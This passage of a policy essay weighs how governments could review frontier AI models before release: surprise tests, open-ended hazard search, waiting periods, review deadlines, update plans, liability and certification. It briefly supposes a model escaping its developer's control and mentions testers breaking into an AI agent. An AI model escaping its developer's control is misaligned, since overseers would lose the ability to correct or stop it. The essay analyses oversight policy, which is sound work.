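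A Hangzhou company failed China's test without learning why, and had to guess what to fix. Reviewers can avoid this by explaining a failure and then replacing the test. Replacing it costs the reviewer money, since good tests are expensive, but the developer's staff can then study the model instead of the reviewer.

Surprise tests still cover only dangers that the reviewer has thought of. A rule could keep open-ended search going by requiring some of it and shortening the list of required tests to make room. In the invented example of a model with six hazards, a careful team found fewer hazards once a rule required 80 staff-weeks of listed tests. If the rule instead required 40 staff-weeks of listed tests and 20 of open-ended search, the careful team would still find 4.49 hazards on average, because it already does that much of both. The careless developer would find 3.44, compared with 2.95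 under the longer list, and would need 20 fewer staff-weeks.

The improvement depends on the careless developer searching properly. If it assigned the open search to people who found nothing, it would find only 2.59 hazards, fewer than under the longer list. A reviewer could ask for a log of what the searchers tried, which embedded evaluators could check against the company's computer records. Outside specialists could also do the search, as CAISI's testers did when they broke into ChatGPT Agent.

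Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's blueprint sets aside time for free search, but a waiting period could provide some. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei has suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days. During the wait, safety staff could study the model without competing with capability researchers for access. They would also need computing power, which a waiting period alone doesn't oblige the company to provide.

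Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. Time before training can be more useful to a safety team than time before release, because the team can still change how the company builds the model.

### Protection for early reports

In the earlier invented example, a $2 million search for hazards did not pay, because reporting a hazard led to a delay that cost $40 million. Suppose the reviewer promised a quick decision if a company reported a hazard itself and had a plan to fix it. If this cut the cost of the delay to $10 million, finding a hazard would be worth $40 million after the repair. A 10 percent chance of finding one would then be worth $4 million, more than the search costs, so the company would search.

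There is some precedent in aviation, where people who promptly report accidental violations can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The AI proposals mostly protect people other than the developer. Anthropic's framework would protect employees who report dangers and would keep incident reports out of public records. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices.

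Protecting the developer could reward negligence. A company might skip precautions, report the resulting flaw a week before launch and ask for lenient treatment. Lawmakers could protect the company only from fines and extra delay, so that it would still owe damages to anyone the flaw injured. They could also withdraw the protection from a company that had known about the hazard for months. Amodei takes a similar view of compliance in general, writing that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

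No such protection can guarantee that a model will be released. If a team finds that its model helps people build biological weapons, the company has to fix the problem or withhold the model, even if it reported the problem honestly. The promise of a quick decision therefore works best for hazards that the company can fix in days or weeks.

### When the review ends

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to finish each evaluation by a deadline set in law. If CAISI ran out of time, staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A deadline gives safety teams a date to plan around, which the White House's process does not. It also gives reviewers a reason to ask only for evidence they have time to read.

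Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest. Suppose CAISI can finish two evaluations a month, the deadline is one month, and five developers submit models at once. Three models could go on sale without an evaluation. Developers might learn to submit at busy times. Khan suggests funding CAISI according to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. With one extra month and no new submissions, CAISI could evaluate two more of the five models, leaving one without an evaluation.

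Deadlines can also push reviewers into bad decisions. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. OpenAI's plan would not force CAISI to approve anything, but a rushed evaluation could miss a hazard and still reassure the public.

Sexton's proposal for staged release suggests another way to handle a missed deadline. The developer could release the model to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure while the reviewer finished the review. OpenAI continued human red teaming during its limited preview of GPT-5.6, so a partial release can leave time for safety work. A partial release would be less suitable for a model that might escape its developer's control, since trusted customers could not prevent the escape.

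### Updates to an approved model

Developers change their models so often that a full review of every change would leave a safety team little time for anything else. The FDA has faced the same problem with software in medical devices. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a company can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and how it will control the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

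A frontier developer could, for example, get advance permission to strengthen a filter, provided that the new version blocked at least as many dangerous requests in an agreed test. This would avoid the mistake of review boards that delay improvements along with new risks. Similarly, under Anthropic's framework, weakening safeguards triggers a new system card but strengthening them does not. OpenAI's blueprint also calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions but doesn't say what they should be.

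The medical comparison is weakest for changes to the model itself. Software that reads scans has a narrow task, so its maker can check whether an update makes it less accurate. Further training might make a general-purpose model better at both programming and hacking, and a test of programming alone would not reveal the improvement in hacking. A company could also describe a large change as a routine one, as Boeing did with MCAS. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when an assumption no longer holds. For a pre-authorised plan, one assumption might be that a model's score on a hacking test stays below a set level.

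### Disclosure, liability and certification

Disclosure is the lightest alternative to approval, but even a complete report doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Companies can adapt reports they already publish, and competitors and researchers can look for errors in them. But Khan points out that a developer following OpenAI's blueprint would write its own report and decide what to leave out. She suggests that the developer file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check whether the public version was complete.

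Liability leaves a safety team free to choose its own tests, because it applies only after something goes wrong. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts liability for accidents that a developer causes directly but not for customers' misuse of a model. He notes that only about half of the money awarded in liability lawsuits reaches victims. He also imagines someone selling water from a spring that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should pay for everything its drinkers ever do. But this comparison omits that an AI developer can often block dangerous requests, whereas the seller has no control over what people do after drinking.

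Ball proposes private certification as an alternative. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, developers would be immune from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission could revoke the private body's licence.

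Certification would move much of the outside checking out of the weeks before a launch, and competing certifiers could try different methods. They might also compete to be lenient, which is why Ball wants the government to audit them. The immunity from misuse lawsuits could also discourage open-ended search. In the earlier example, a $2 million search had a 10 percent chance of finding a hazard that would cost $10 million to repair but an expected $60 million if it went unnoticed. If immunity removed more than $30 million of that loss, finding the hazard would be worth less than $20 million to the company, and the search would be worth less than it cost, even if review caused no delay. The certifier would then have to require the search that the threat of lawsuits had encouraged.

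Khan argues that damages and disclosure are weakest against the worst dangers because neither can undo a catastrophe. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, also to prevent harm. Even OpenAI, whose blueprint leaves release decisions to developers, says in a later policy statement that federal testing should help prevent harm.

### The case against a veto

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes any requirement for government permission. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that officials would use the power for political ends and that companies would compete for their favour. He compares models to books and other speech, which American law can punish after publication but rarely restricts beforehand. He also warns that reviews would be slow, noting that safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years.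 Meanwhile, he says, foreign developers would keep releasing models that anyone could download.

Castro would give CAISI more money and keep its testing voluntary. Government testing in 2025 supports his view, because OpenAI and Anthropic invited the testers and quickly fixed the flaws they found. But both companies already took testing seriously. Sexton replies that a developer can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time, and Amodei argues that a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

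Sexton also thinks a statutory process would limit the political influence that officials already have. The government took Fable offline without a systematic evaluation and treated OpenAI's similar GPT-5.5 quite differently. His argument is persuasive if the law sets clear grounds for a decision and lets a company challenge it in court, but a vague statute could make the same influence permanent.

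The comparison with speech is stronger for a model's political opinions than for its ability to break into a hospital's computers. Castro's worry about delay is reasonable. OpenAI's blueprint would set a deadline for each evaluation, but Sexton sets none in the memo and concedes that government agencies can take years to act. A legal deadline could address the delay, but not Castro's point about foreign models. Amodei would restrict China's access to chips and protect American models from theft, which might slow Chinese developers but would not remove models that people have already downloaded. An American veto could therefore keep the most capable American models from causing harm for a while, but defenders would need to use that time to repair the insecure software that Castro considers the underlying problem.
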